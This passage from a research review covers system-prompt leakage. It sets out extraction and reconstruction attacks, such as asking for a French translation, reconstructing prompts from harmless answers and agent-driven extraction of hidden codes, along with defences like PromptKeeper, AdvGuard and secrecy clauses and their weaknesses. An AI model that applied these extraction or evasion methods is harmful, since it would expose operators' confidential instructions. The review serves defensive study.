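A good guess at the prompt also helped identify the model behind a service. The team set up 60 services, combining six models with ten prompts each. For each service, they gave their guess to all six models and picked the model whose answers were most similar to the service's. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice.

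#### Larger models

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito suggested that prompts are easier to extract from more capable models, because those models are better at following any instruction, including an attacker's. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its leakage rate was 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with only 11 models.

The evidence is better for attacks that need skill from the model. Requests for the prompt in an altered form, meant to get past the team's five-word filter, almost always failed on Alpaca-7B and usually worked on the largest Llama-2. Vicuna-33B, between them in size, leaked 35% of its prompts on average. The team did not measure how often the filter would block a harmless reply, such as an assistant explaining its purpose in the words of its prompt.

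### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested whether an attacker could recover an assistant's prompt without making suspicious requests. They gave each assistant four harmless requests, asking it to describe itself, suggest questions for users, name situations in which it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT. They asked for 16 short answers to each request, 64 in all. A second model then had to reconstruct the prompt from these answers.

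The second model learned the probability

p(x | y₁, y₂, …, y₆₄)

of a prompt x given the answers. It had 222 million parameters, tiny by the standards of chatbots, and trained in four hours on one graphics card. To save memory, the researchers had it encode each answer separately before combining them. Full comparison of every token with every other needs memory proportional to n²l² for n answers of length l. Separate encoding needs only nl², and it cost little accuracy.

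The team trained this model on synthetic prompts and the answers GPT-3.5 gave when using them. They then tested it on new synthetic prompts, real GPT instructions and donated prompts. They measured cosine similarity and F1, and also asked GPT-4o whether the true and reconstructed prompts would be likely to produce similar outputs.

| Test set | Cosine similarity × 100 | F1 × 100 | Judged likely to produce similar outputs |
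|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 98.1 | 73.8 | 99.0% |
| Real | 89.9 | 37.6 | 65.5% |
| Donated | 83.9 | 28.8 | 77.2% |

The result for real prompts rests on a small sample. There were 29 real test prompts, so 65.5% means 19 of them.

The scores also conflict. Reconstructions of donated prompts were less similar to the originals than reconstructions of real prompts were, but GPT-4o accepted more of the donated ones. When the researchers trained their model further on 50 donated prompts, F1 rose from 28.8 to 47.9, but the share of reconstructions that GPT-4o accepted fell from 77.2% to 54.5%. The researchers consider GPT-4o's judgments noisy because it sometimes rejected prompts that were nearly the same.

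Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, because it barely falls when a reconstruction leaves out detail. For synthetic prompts that averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 204. Compared with results for prompts of the length the model was trained on, cosine similarity fell only from 97.8 to 97.4, while F1 fell from 74.5 to 61.8.

Reconstruction can only recover what affects the answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that tells the assistant to act as a historian until the user types a certain word, and then as a futurist. Unless someone types that word, the answers don't reflect the futurist instruction, and reconstruction misses it.

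### Tests of defences

Yang and colleagues sort existing defences into three families: adding wording to the prompt, checking the model's replies, and replacing the prompt with something people can't read. Other defences inspect the user's messages before the model receives them. A defence should be judged by what it stops, how much it worsens the assistant for ordinary users, and how well it works once attackers know about it, but few experiments test all three.

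#### Replacing replies that leak

PromptKeeper, the defence developed by Jiang and colleagues, checks each reply before the user sees it. It asks how predictable the reply was to the model, given the prompt p and the query q:

M = (1/n) × Σ log P(rᵢ | p, q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the reply. In advance, the operator collects values of M from replies that are likely to leak the prompt and from replies written without it, and fits a bell curve to each group. PromptKeeper then compares the heights of the two curves at the value of M for the new reply:

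Λ = height of the "leak" curve / height of the "no leak" curve

If Λ is low enough, the user gets the reply. Otherwise the model writes a new reply using a dummy prompt, a bland text about as long as the real prompt. The researchers set the cut-off so that, if the curves are accurate, 5% of leaking replies reach the user.

The evaluation of PromptKeeper used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 79 real, 50 synthetic and 151 donated prompts. One attack used 16 known extraction requests, and the other was the reconstruction method of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov. The next table gives F1 × 100 for the real prompts on Llama.

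| Protection | Extraction requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 |
| Secrecy clause | 55.6 | 31.5 |
| Second model rewrites suspicious messages | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| New reply if cosine similarity to the prompt is high | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 |
| No prompt installed | 12.6 | 22.0 |

The last row gives the baseline for the others. An assistant without a prompt has nothing to leak, yet it scores 12.6 or 22.0. Its cosine similarity is 73 with extraction requests and 83 with ordinary questions, so a cosine similarity of 83 in this test is not evidence of a leak.

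PromptKeeper removed nearly all the leakage above this floor for extraction requests, but less of it for ordinary questions. On ordinary questions, Llama scored 11.6 points above the floor without protection and 2.5 points above it with PromptKeeper, so about a fifth of the excess remained. On Mistral, about two fifths remained. The figures for extraction requests are averages over all 16 requests, while a real attacker would keep the best reply.

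False alarms make the assistant less useful to ordinary users. If PromptKeeper wrongly flagged a reply from the wine assistant, the visitor would get an answer from a general chatbot with no information about the house Rioja. Jiang and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-4 write questions for each prompt and rate how well the answers followed it, from 1 to 10. PromptKeeper combined low leakage with high adherence better than the alternatives, and loosening the cut-off improved adherence further.

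These ratings may not reflect ordinary use very well. The published questions for one real GPT, which writes search-friendly articles, include requests for a song, a logo and legal advice. GPT-4 had to give low marks to helpful answers outside the assistant's scope, so the ratings partly measure whether an assistant refuses such requests.

Jiang and colleagues adapted one attack to their own defence, PromptKeeper. They gave an assistant a limit of 100 words and had an attacker ask it to repeat sentences containing guesses at the limit. One version of PromptKeeper returned nothing when it detected a leak. This happened whenever the guess was close, which revealed the limit. The standard version, which substitutes a new reply when it detects a leak, repeated the sentence every time and so revealed nothing.

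Builders of GPTs can't install PromptKeeper. It needs the probability of every token, so only a company that runs its own model, or a provider such as OpenAI, could use it.

#### Rebuilding store assistants with a protective clause

To test a defence that any builder could use, Wu and colleagues rebuilt top-ranked GPTs on OpenAI's platform from instructions they had extracted. They chose GPTs that had outside services or files as well as built-in tools. They couldn't copy the connections to those services, so they had one of OpenAI's own GPTs use the leaked details to write technical descriptions to replace them.

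The paper doesn't state how many copies the team made, but its leak percentages fit 27. Without protection, the best attack extracted the instructions from 26 of them. Because the team knew what it had put into the copies, it could also compare the output with the true text. The paper reports that the attacks recovered the information accurately but gives no similarity score.

The team then added its secrecy clause, which stopped all 13 attacks on the instructions, and a second clause to protect the names of tools and files. Before this, all 27 copies had leaked details of the outside services, both when the researchers asked for them in the chat and when the request came from another application that the assistant could read. With the clauses added, 2 copies leaked these details in the chat and 6 leaked them through the other application.

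Zero out of 27 is a good result, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The test also used attacks that weren't adapted to the clause.

The researchers left the effect on ordinary use for future work. Some harm seems likely, because the second clause forbids the assistant to name its tools or files, and users sometimes have good reasons to ask which document an answer came from.

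#### Watching for suspicious queries

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, from October 2026, presents AdvGuard, which works in stages and needs access only to the user's messages, not to the system prompt, the model's probabilities or its replies.

A trained classifier first gives each message a risk score and blocks it if the score is above 0.8. AdvGuard then converts the message to an embedding and links it to the most similar earlier message in the session, provided the cosine similarity is high enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a growing cluster of links. For each cluster C, AdvGuard adds up the similarities:

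s = Σ sim(qᵢ, qⱼ), over all linked pairs in C

If s is unusually high compared with other clusters, a small neural network checks whether the pattern of links looks like an attack. If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The researchers tested AdvGuard on nine ordinary messages for every attack message. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly blocked at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. It added 33 milliseconds per message on average.

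These false alarms would matter more in a real service. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and blocks 1% of ordinary messages, about 91% of the messages it blocks are attacks when the mixture is like the test's. If only one message in 1,000 is an attack, that share falls to about 9%. Most blocked users would then be innocent, and some would lose the rest of their session.

Short conversations are another problem because the later stages take over only once a cluster has 30 messages. Conversations in WildChat, one of the study's sets of real chats, average about 12 turns, so in many conversations the classifier would probably be the only stage in use. When the researchers tested it alone on WildChat, it caught 69% of attack messages and wrongly blocked 18.3% of ordinary ones.

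The study also tested AdvGuard against two programs, PLeak and LeakAgent, that refine their queries based on the assistant's replies. The researchers installed donated prompts in four models and compared several defences. The table gives the range of substring match scores across the four models, where 1 means every prompt leaked in full.

| Defence | PLeak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.98 |
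| Protective instructions around the user's message | 0.48–0.91 | 0.37–0.95 |
| Filter on replies | 0.09–0.29 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Prompt replaced by an obfuscated version | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.14 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| AdvGuard | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.09 |

On this score, PromptKeeper did better than AdvGuard in seven of the eight comparisons. AdvGuard's main advantage is that it needs very little access.

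Although the programs adapted to replies and refusals, nobody designed them to evade AdvGuard. An attacker who knew how it worked could spread the queries over several accounts or vary them enough to avoid forming a cluster. The researchers argue that both methods would make an attack slower and more expensive, but they did not test either.

### Secrets hidden in prompts

A researcher can avoid the difficulties of scoring by hiding a random string in the prompt and checking whether it appears in the model's output. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, published in November 2026, used this method on 363 models available through OpenRouter. The researchers call the project Nevan. Each model received a short system prompt containing a 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form.

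The attacker was an AI agent guided by a researcher. It reached the models through a program that removed the code from every reply and reported only whether the attack had succeeded, so the agent could not copy the code from one conversation into another.

The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 81.5%. The share rises to 85.5% without the 17 that could not take part, for example because they produced only audio.

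Extraction was easy for most of the models. Techniques the researchers had prepared in advance produced 234 of the 296 successes. The agent added another 59 in an unguided run of about five and a half hours. The researcher then helped it with the remaining models, and they succeeded with one more in about 2,700 further conversations.

The study can't show which technique works best, because each technique was tried only on the models for which the previous ones had failed. The first technique, a request to translate the instructions into French, succeeded with 116 models. Another language might have worked just as well.

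The 50 models that kept the code include many of the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 revealed it. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5 kept the code but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. The study recorded no repeated trials for each model and technique, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

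A code is also an unusual secret because it looks like a password, the prompt forbids disclosing it, and the assistant doesn't need it to answer questions. A model might withhold the code but describe its other instructions freely, or repeat a meaningless code but refuse to disclose a customer's bank details. Nevan did not test defences or measure any effect on ordinary use.

### How far the results carry to deployed assistants

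#### Test prompts in the training data

Leaked and donated prompts have been on the public web for years, so a model's training data may include them. The model might then complete a prompt partly from memory, and a test would overstate how much the model reveals about prompts that were not in its training data. PromptKeeper's calculations assume that the model has no prior information about the prompt.

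None of the experiments in this section was designed to measure this effect, but two of their results are relevant. Jiang and colleagues sent extraction requests to models with no prompt installed, and the replies had little in common with the real prompts, so the models were not simply reciting them. The test is weak because the requests gave no hint of which prompt to recall.

The other result comes from the AdvGuard study, which included GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, three years before Awesome ChatGPT Prompts existed. Without a defence, one attack extracted 73% of the donated prompts from GPT-2 word for word, and the other extracted 89%. Extraction evidently doesn't depend on the model having memorised the prompts. The rates for the newer LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 were 89% to 95%, but these models differ from GPT-2 in so many ways that memorisation may have played no part in the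 difference.

A direct test would compare leaked prompts with newly written ones of similar length and style. Nevan's random code avoids the problem because it could not have been in any model's training data. The code now appears in the paper, so a later test would need a new one.

#### Synthetic prompts

The reconstruction experiment recovered synthetic prompts more accurately than real ones, with F1 about twice as high. Part of this gap may arise because the second model was trained only on synthetic prompts. Further training on 50 real prompts did not help, perhaps because 50 were too few.

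The gap between synthetic and real prompts is much smaller when the attacker asks for the prompt directly. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, extraction requests scored 62.5 on synthetic prompts and 56.3 on real ones with Llama, and 65.0 and 59.2 with Mistral. This makes sense, because direct extraction copies the prompt instead of inferring it. Synthetic prompts are therefore a reasonable substitute for real ones in tests of direct extraction, but less so in tests of reconstruction.

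#### Missing platform text and filters

In most of these experiments, researchers accessed the model through an API or ran it on their own machines. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov presented their system prompts as an earlier message from the assistant, which carries less authority than a true system prompt. A deployed assistant may also have a platform's opening text, tools and filters, which can make extraction easier or harder.

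Wu and colleagues came closest to real conditions, because their copies ran on OpenAI's platform. But none of the experiments ran the same prompts both on and off the platform, so they don't measure the platform's effect.

#### Changing models

Nevan provides the best evidence that results depend on the model, since the same short prompt and code produced different outcomes on models from the same family. Tests of defences have used much weaker models than companies now deploy. PromptKeeper's main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the AdvGuard study used GPT-2 and three newer open models.

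The test prompts are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on current models, although PromptKeeper would need a provider that shares the model's token probabilities.

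## What the instructions of store assistants contain

The recovered instructions of an average store assistant fill about a page. Researchers have counted the topics, rules and tools in these instructions. Nobody appears to have counted how many assistants' instructions contain something the builder had reason to hide, so the only evidence on that question is individual examples.

### Role, rules and examples

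*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* describes three usual parts of a GPT's instructions. The first gives the assistant a role and a goal, the second sets rules for handling users' input and formatting replies, and the third gives sample answers for the model to imitate. This division follows OpenAI's guidance to builders, and the researchers did not count how many GPTs had each part. OpenAI still gives builders similar advice, telling them to write steps in the form "when X happens, do Y", to prefer positive instructions to long lists of prohibitions, and to add short examples if the assistant has to classify things.

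Neumann and colleagues did count, using seven topics of their own:

- the assistant's role and identity
- its abilities and subject
- the style and structure of its replies
- safety and law
- tools and technical setting
- general values, such as objectivity
- the quality of answers

Neumann and colleagues used a language model to score all 1,309 prompts in their data set for these topics, first as whole documents and then sentence by sentence. GPT instructions and the prompts of general-purpose products both covered all seven topics, most of them at similar rates. The main difference in wording was that role and identity took up over 40% of the text segments in GPT instructions, compared with over 25% in the general-purpose prompts. Tools and technical setting came up in over 20% of GPT instructions and over 40% of general-purpose prompts. Neumann and colleagues warn that a topic with many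 sentences did not necessarily matter most to the writer, since a rule such as "be harmless" needs only two words.

### The drafting tool's layout

Willison found that OpenAI's drafting chatbot has a set list of topics to cover. In *OpenAI GPT Builder's Prompt & Instructions*, Wolf published a copy of the chatbot's system prompt, which he had extracted by simply asking for it. Wolf worked for Pickaxe, which sells a rival tool for making assistants. The prompt requires the chatbot to cover five areas in no more than 8,000 characters. The table shows what the chatbot might write for Cellar Guide, the invented wine assistant.

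| Area | What the text should settle | Possible sentence for Cellar Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Role and Goal | Who the assistant is and what it tells users | Cellar Guide helps people choose a wine for a meal. |
| Constraints | How to prevent unexpected behavior | It avoids recommending spirits. |
| Guidelines | How to conduct the conversation | It suggests three wines, with the house label first whenever that is a reasonable match. |
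| Clarification | Whether to ask about unclear requests or fill in the gaps | If the user names no dish, it asks for one. |
| Personalization | Personality and tone | It is warm and never snobbish. |

Only the third sentence contains the merchant's business rule. The other four are there because the chatbot has to fill in its plan, and the merchant may have agreed to them without much thought. A reader of the leaked text could easily assume all five were deliberate choices.

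The chatbot is instructed to combine the areas without naming them, but it seems to break this rule. Some recovered instructions have the headings "Role and Goal", "Constraints" and "Guidelines", which is a fairly good sign that the chatbot drafted them. OpenAI also seems to have revised the plan at some point. The copy in *GPTs Builder Instructions* (Tz-H, 2023), posted a week after GPTs launched, opens with the same sentence as Wolf's copy but soon differs.

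Secrecy is not among the five areas. Wu and colleagues note that the chatbot does not add protective wording by itself, so a builder who wants a secrecy clause has to ask for one or type it in. This may partly explain why nearly four fifths of the 10,000 GPTs in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* had no such clause.

On its training site, OpenAI recommends letting ChatGPT draft the instructions and then editing them by hand. In *Lost / Unsaved Update with GPT Builder*, a thread on the company's forum, a contributor advised builders not to return to the chatbot after editing, because it was likely to overwrite their wording. There seems to be no estimate of how many store assistants have instructions that the chatbot drafted.

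### Length

The GPT instructions in Neumann and colleagues' data set averaged 2,841 characters, about a third of the drafting chatbot's limit. In the same study, the community collections of general-purpose prompts averaged from 4,782 to 19,345 characters. The leaked Claude prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined are far longer still.

Ordinary GPTs probably have shorter instructions than the average for GPTs suggests. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, which sampled obscure assistants as well as popular ones, found that many had very brief instructions, often only a few characters long. Collectors have little reason to save a three-word text, so such instructions are probably rare in public collections.

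Most GPTs have no secrecy clause in their instructions. For those that do, the researchers plotted the clause's length and its share of the text but gave no averages. The share depends heavily on how much else the builder wrote. A 100-character clause would make up 3.4% of the instructions if the rest came to 2,841 characters, and half if the rest came to 100.

### Tools, files and outside services

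Instructions also specify when the model should use built-in tools, outside services and the builder's files. Wu and colleagues searched the instructions of 96 top-ranked GPTs for sentences about these components.

| What the instructions call on | GPTs | Share of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools only | 52 | 54% |
| Built-in tools and outside services | about 19 | 20% |
| Outside services only | about 11 | 11% |
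| Tools and files | 5 | 5% |
| None of these | 9 | 9% |

The counts are calculated from percentages in the paper. Those in the second and third rows also depend on the assumption that all five GPTs with files used built-in tools, which brings the number of GPTs using such tools to 76. Of these, 65 used web search, 48 used image generation and 40 used the code-running tool. The paper gives the last share as 55.6%, but 40 of 76 is 52.6%, so the paper's figure is probably a misprint. Most GPTs with outside services had only one, and about one in six had two or three. Of the 24 files, 17 belonged to Grimoire, a programming assistant, and four to Wolfram.

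Wu and colleagues suggest that files are rare because web search already answers most questions that need current information. Their counting method may be a better explanation, since it would miss files that a GPT's instructions never mention. Zhang and colleagues had found files in at least a quarter (2,638) of the 10,000 most used GPTs in 2024.

Outside services are probably less common in the store as a whole than among its top-ranked GPTs. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* found them in 1,568 of its 10,000 GPTs (16%), compared with about a third of the top-ranked ones. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024), a survey of 334,000 GPTs, found the built-in web browsing tool switched on in a large majority and image generation in a smaller but still significant share. Browsing is also more common than image generation among the top-ranked GPTs. However, the survey counted every tool that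 was switched on, even if the builder never mentioned it in the instructions, while Wu and colleagues counted only the tools that builders told their assistants to use.

### Rules that a reply can break

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) counted the rules in real prompts. They wanted realistic material for training models to obey the system prompt and testing whether models obey it. Their GPT instructions came from two public collections of extracted prompts, including LouisShark's. They added prompts from HuggingChat, a free service where people had openly shared their assistants' prompts, so only part of the set is leaked.

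Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used to list every *guardrail* in each prompt, meaning an instruction that a reply clearly either follows or breaks, such as an order to answer only in English. An order to be funny doesn't count. The prompts had 5.1 guardrails on average, and those from the GPT Store tended to have more than those from HuggingChat.

Mu and colleagues raised this average by discarding prompts without any guardrails, such as simple role-playing prompts. They probably lowered it by also discarding extremely long prompts and GPTs that relied on uploaded files or outside services. At least 65% of the final 1,864 prompts must have come from HuggingChat, since the researchers had only 651 GPT instructions before the last rounds of filtering. GPT instructions that contain any guardrails therefore probably average more than 5.1.

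The guardrails that Mu and colleagues give as examples include fixed formats, limits on subject, set replies to particular messages and orders to keep something secret, though they did not sort the guardrails by kind. One prompt, for a character called Carlos the Duck, has seven guardrails. Three restrict Carlos to quacks and described actions and forbid human language. The other four protect a secret backstory, which the user can unlock only with a certain phrase.

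Rules limiting an assistant to one subject may look more common in these examples than they are in the store. Mu and colleagues edited 14 of the prompts for clarity for their tests and added to each a rule that the assistant must stay on task. One of the 14, for an assistant that writes sales emails to strangers, forbids other topics, but the published text does not show whether the builder or the researchers wrote that rule.

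#### Whether assistants follow the rules

A leaked rule shows what a builder asked for, but the assistant may not have followed it. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the prompt of a real GPT, an adventure game set in Amsterdam. They ran 100 conversations for each number of rules, triggering each rule in turn, and counted a conversation as a success only if the model followed every rule. The success rate of all five models approached zero as the number of rules grew.

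This test is strict because one lapse is enough to fail. If a model follows each of G rules with probability q, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability

q^G

With q = 0.95, the model would follow all of five rules 77% of the time and all of 20 rules 36% of the time. A result close to zero at 20 rules implies that the models were much less reliable than this on each rule. Even q = 0.8 would give a success rate of about 1% at 20 rules.

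In a separate test with 239 handwritten messages, some of which conflicted with the assistant's rules, GPT-4o followed the rules in 65% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in 83%. An added list of banned words made about half the cases harder. Both models are old, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The same instructions may work better on its successors, but most of the leaked GPT instructions in the collections date from the years when GPTs ran on models like these two, so users may often have found that the assistant ignored some of its rules.

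### What builders hide

Three of the prompts that Mu and colleagues print show how different the hidden part can be.

| | Proofreader | Start-up consultant | Carlos the Duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Correct the user's text, fixing awkward parts unless told otherwise | Analyse a technology start-up with three standard business frameworks | Play a duck in Baltimore's harbour |
| Rule for format | End every message with a fixed note | Give three or four bullet points per framework | Use only quacks and described actions |
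| Response to prying | Turn the user's message into a joke | Refuse in set words, then mock the user | Stay in character |
| What the user cannot see | The order to recommend a browser extension in every message | Mainly the names of the frameworks and the layout | The backstory and how to unlock it |

#### Expertise

The expertise in the consultant's instructions consists of textbook frameworks (SWOT, PEST and Porter's Five Forces) that business students learn in their first year. Users can see the names of these frameworks in the results anyway. The email writer's instructions contain a little more craft. They tell the assistant to address one prospect at a time, keep a neutral tone, and ask for details of the product and the recipient before it writes. Someone who sells for a living might find that useful, though it would not take long to work out.

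Nine of the 96 top-ranked GPTs in Wu and colleagues' study had no tools or files, so good wording may be enough to make an assistant popular. But an obvious name or an early start could also explain their popularity.

#### A thin wrapper

Some instructions, such as those Jiang and colleagues print for DevRel Guide, add very little to the ordinary model. GPTs whose instructions are only a few characters long must be even closer to plain ChatGPT. A leak of such instructions would mainly reveal that the builder added almost nothing. That could embarrass anyone charging for the assistant, but a competitor would learn nothing from the text.

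#### Promotion

The proofreader's note recommends using the GPT with the browser extension editGPT. Users see this advertisement in every reply, so the builder has hidden only the instruction to repeat it. Cellar Guide's rule about the house label is more troubling, because it disguises promotion as advice. At least one of the 14 test prompts promotes a product, but Mu and colleagues chose the 14 for testing, so they don't show how common promotion is in the store.

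#### Rules a user might object to

Users might dislike a few of the rules in these examples if they knew about them. The Amsterdam game must take at least 50 messages before the player finds the treasure. That may make the game better, but it also keeps people playing. Under another prompt, the assistant must always answer as Paul Graham, a well-known investor and essayist, and give business advice in his name. Graham might object to this, though users who know the assistant is imitating him may not.

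Neither rule is sinister, and these few published examples can't show how common worse rules are. Some GPTs also collect more personal data than they need. Researchers found this by comparing the instructions with the technical descriptions of outside services.

Neumann and colleagues have released their data set, so a team could properly count how many of its 1,107 GPT instructions contain product recommendations, undisclosed preferences or orders to mislead. The team would have to check the original files for web addresses, which are an obvious sign of promotion.

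### How far store builders stand for other operators

Many people made GPTs for one narrow task or for themselves. Neumann and colleagues mention one that teaches German to beginners and another that designs logos for health apps. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that GPT creation surged and then slowed. Of the 16,717 GPTs in their original sample, which another group had collected by March 2024, nearly 9,000 appeared in the first month and about 12,500 in the first two. The researchers attribute the slowdown partly to fading excitement and the lack of ways to earn money, and note that many builders had no technical background. Much of the store is therefore the early work of people who were trying out a new product and had little reason to keep improving their GPTs.

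Most of these assistants also had few users. The 14,904 GPTs that were still accessible when the team updated its data had about 18 million conversations in total, or 1,206 each on average. If use was as concentrated as Zhang and colleagues found, with 1% of GPTs accounting for 90% of it, the other 99% would have averaged only about 120 conversations each. An airline's support chatbot might have that many by early morning, and the airline would have far more reason to test and revise its prompt.

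Mu and colleagues found that HuggingChat assistants had fewer rules than GPTs and covered noticeably different topics. They suggest that this may be because making a GPT required a paid subscription at the time, while HuggingChat was free. If a monthly fee can change what people build, a commercial contract, a legal department and thousands of customers should change it much more.

None of these counts include paid deployments outside the stores. The general-purpose prompts in Neumann and colleagues' comparison do not fill this gap, because they come mainly from well-known products such as ChatGPT and coding assistants. A firm that builds a support chatbot through OpenAI's API, somewhere between a hobbyist and a large vendor, can write its own code to check replies or look up a customer's order, so it does not have to put every rule into the prompt. It also does not need the drafting chatbot,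 so its prompt may be laid out quite differently.

The seven topics probably carry over to such operators, because they appear in both hobbyists' instructions and the prompts of large products. The proportions are much less likely to carry over. Store instructions are weak evidence of how long a bank's or an airline's prompt is, how many rules it has, or whether it steers customers toward the company's own products.

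## What the leaked prompts of commercial products contain

The instructions of an average store assistant fill about a page, but the leaked system prompt of a commercial chatbot can fill fifty. In 2026 two teams examined large sets of such prompts and interpreted them differently. Patsakis and colleagues counted how many words dealt with each topic and concluded that leaked prompts are best read as configuration files, which are files of settings that control how software runs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, judged whether individual instructions protected users or worked against them, and so read the prompts as a company's policy towards its users.

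### Types of product

Patsakis and colleagues studied 407 files, most of them leaked and unverified, from 62 companies. One researcher sorted the files by type of product.

| Type of product | Files | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| App builder, which makes software from a description | 18 | 7,153 |
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 |
| Autonomous agent, which carries out long tasks alone | 22 | 4,590 |
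| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 |
| Search or research tool | 5 | 989 |

The same researcher judged the general attitude of each file. In 236 files, the instructions were mainly about how to do the job, while 156 files stressed caution and 15 stressed seeking the truth. Of the 171 files in the last two groups, 152 belonged to chat assistants and 19 to narrow assistants. The prompts of coding agents and app builders hardly reveal a company's values, although the public, as the team notes, tends to read leaked prompts that way.

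### What the words are about

To measure content, the team wrote a program that split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and gave each block a single label based on its keywords.

| Function of the text | Share of classified words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
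| Law and intellectual property | 2.1% |
| Defences against planted instructions | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

Text about tools covers, for example, when the model should search the web, how it should edit a file and how it should word a request to another program. This text makes up more than 80% of the prompts for coding and autonomous agents.

The 58% depends heavily on one company. The study gives the number of harm-related terms in Anthropic's 97 files and their rate per 10,000 words, which together imply that these files contain about 900,000 words. That is more than half of the whole corpus, which has roughly 1.66 million words. The team also left near-duplicates in for this count.

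The labels are also rough. Another automated procedure, rather than a person, checked 48 blocks, six for each label, and found 35 of them labelled correctly (73%). That figure gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Weighting each label by its share of the words lowers the accuracy to about 65%.

Errors on this scale would not change the main result. Four of the six blocks labelled as tool text were labelled correctly. If a third of all tool text were mislabelled, and all of that third belonged to safety policy, tool text would still have the larger share, at 39% compared with about 25% for safety policy. However, six blocks are too few to show that the error rate is only a third, so the exact shares could be far off.

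#### Emphatic rules

Prompt writers often stress a rule with capitals or with words such as "never" and "critical". The team found 4,725 lines with such markers and again used keywords to sort them by subject. Of these lines, 639 were about tools, 478 about editing files and code, 468 about formatting and 56 about harmful content.

The ratio is less reliable than it sounds, because the keywords missed nearly half of the emphatic lines. The counts for all nine subjects add up to 2,434, so at least 2,291 lines matched none of them. Some of those lines may concern harm but use words that the program didn't look for.

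Emphasis is also a poor measure of a rule's importance. Claude's 2025 prompt used a plain sentence, with none of the markers the study lists, to ban help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That rule may need no emphasis because training already makes the model refuse, whereas a rule about tools may need capitals because the model keeps breaking it.

### Rules against disclosure

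Patsakis and colleagues also searched their smaller set of 95 files for defences against users who want the prompt and against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. They found at least one defence at 35 of the 62 companies, and most of the 35 relied only on telling the model not to disclose its prompt. The study's breakdown implies that between 27 and 33 companies, roughly half of the 62, gave this instruction.

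Yang and colleagues found a similar rate in a different sample, with defensive instructions in about 52% of the applications whose prompts they recovered. Both rates are well above the 21.6% for store assistants, perhaps because companies have more to lose than hobbyists.

The true rate among commercial products may be higher, since collections miss the products whose rule worked.

### Text that companies share

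Some companies' prompts contain long passages from other companies' prompts. Of the five-word sequences in the prompt for RooCode, a coding agent, 54% also occur in the prompt for Cline. RooCode's developers openly built it from Cline's public code, so the overlap is expected. The prompt for CodeBuddy, from the Chinese company Tencent, shares 50% of its sequences with Cline's and introduces the assistant in the same sentence, with only the name changed.

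The prompts of two browser assistants, one from Anthropic and one from Perplexity, share 40% of their five-word sequences. Both rank the sources of instructions in the same order and list the same kinds of attack. Patsakis and colleagues call this a close paraphrase, but independent writers are unlikely to produce so many identical sequences. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used a third text.

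Companies that build the same kind of product evidently end up with similar rules in different words, and most similarity between companies' prompts does not come from copying. For example, the prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp score 0.915 for similarity in meaning, but only 1.4% of their combined five-word sequences match.

Shared passages matter to anyone who reads a prompt as a statement of company policy, because a sentence that came with someone else's code is weaker evidence of the company's intentions than one it wrote itself.

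### Official Claude prompts and their leaked counterparts

The comparison that Patsakis and colleagues made between official and leaked prompts covers five Claude models.

| Model | Official words | Leaked words | Official text found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
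| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

The last column counts five-word sequences, so even a light paraphrase would score low. Without Sonnet 4.6 the average is 86%.

#### How faithful the leaks are

Four of the leaks reproduce most of the published text almost word for word, which is good evidence that the people who extracted them got real prompts. The match is only weak evidence that the unpublished text is real, though, since a collector could have combined an official prompt with tool descriptions from a different source.

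A low match does not prove that a leak is false either. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The leaked text for Sonnet 4.6 may come from one of these, though nobody has established that.

Leaked copies of the same prompt also differ. Lin and colleagues had a 102,000-character copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt and found a 237,000-character copy in another collection. The longer copy included the full technical definitions of the tools. If the model received all of it, the shorter copy, though five times as long as the official prompt, may contain less than half of the full text.

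#### What the official release leaves out

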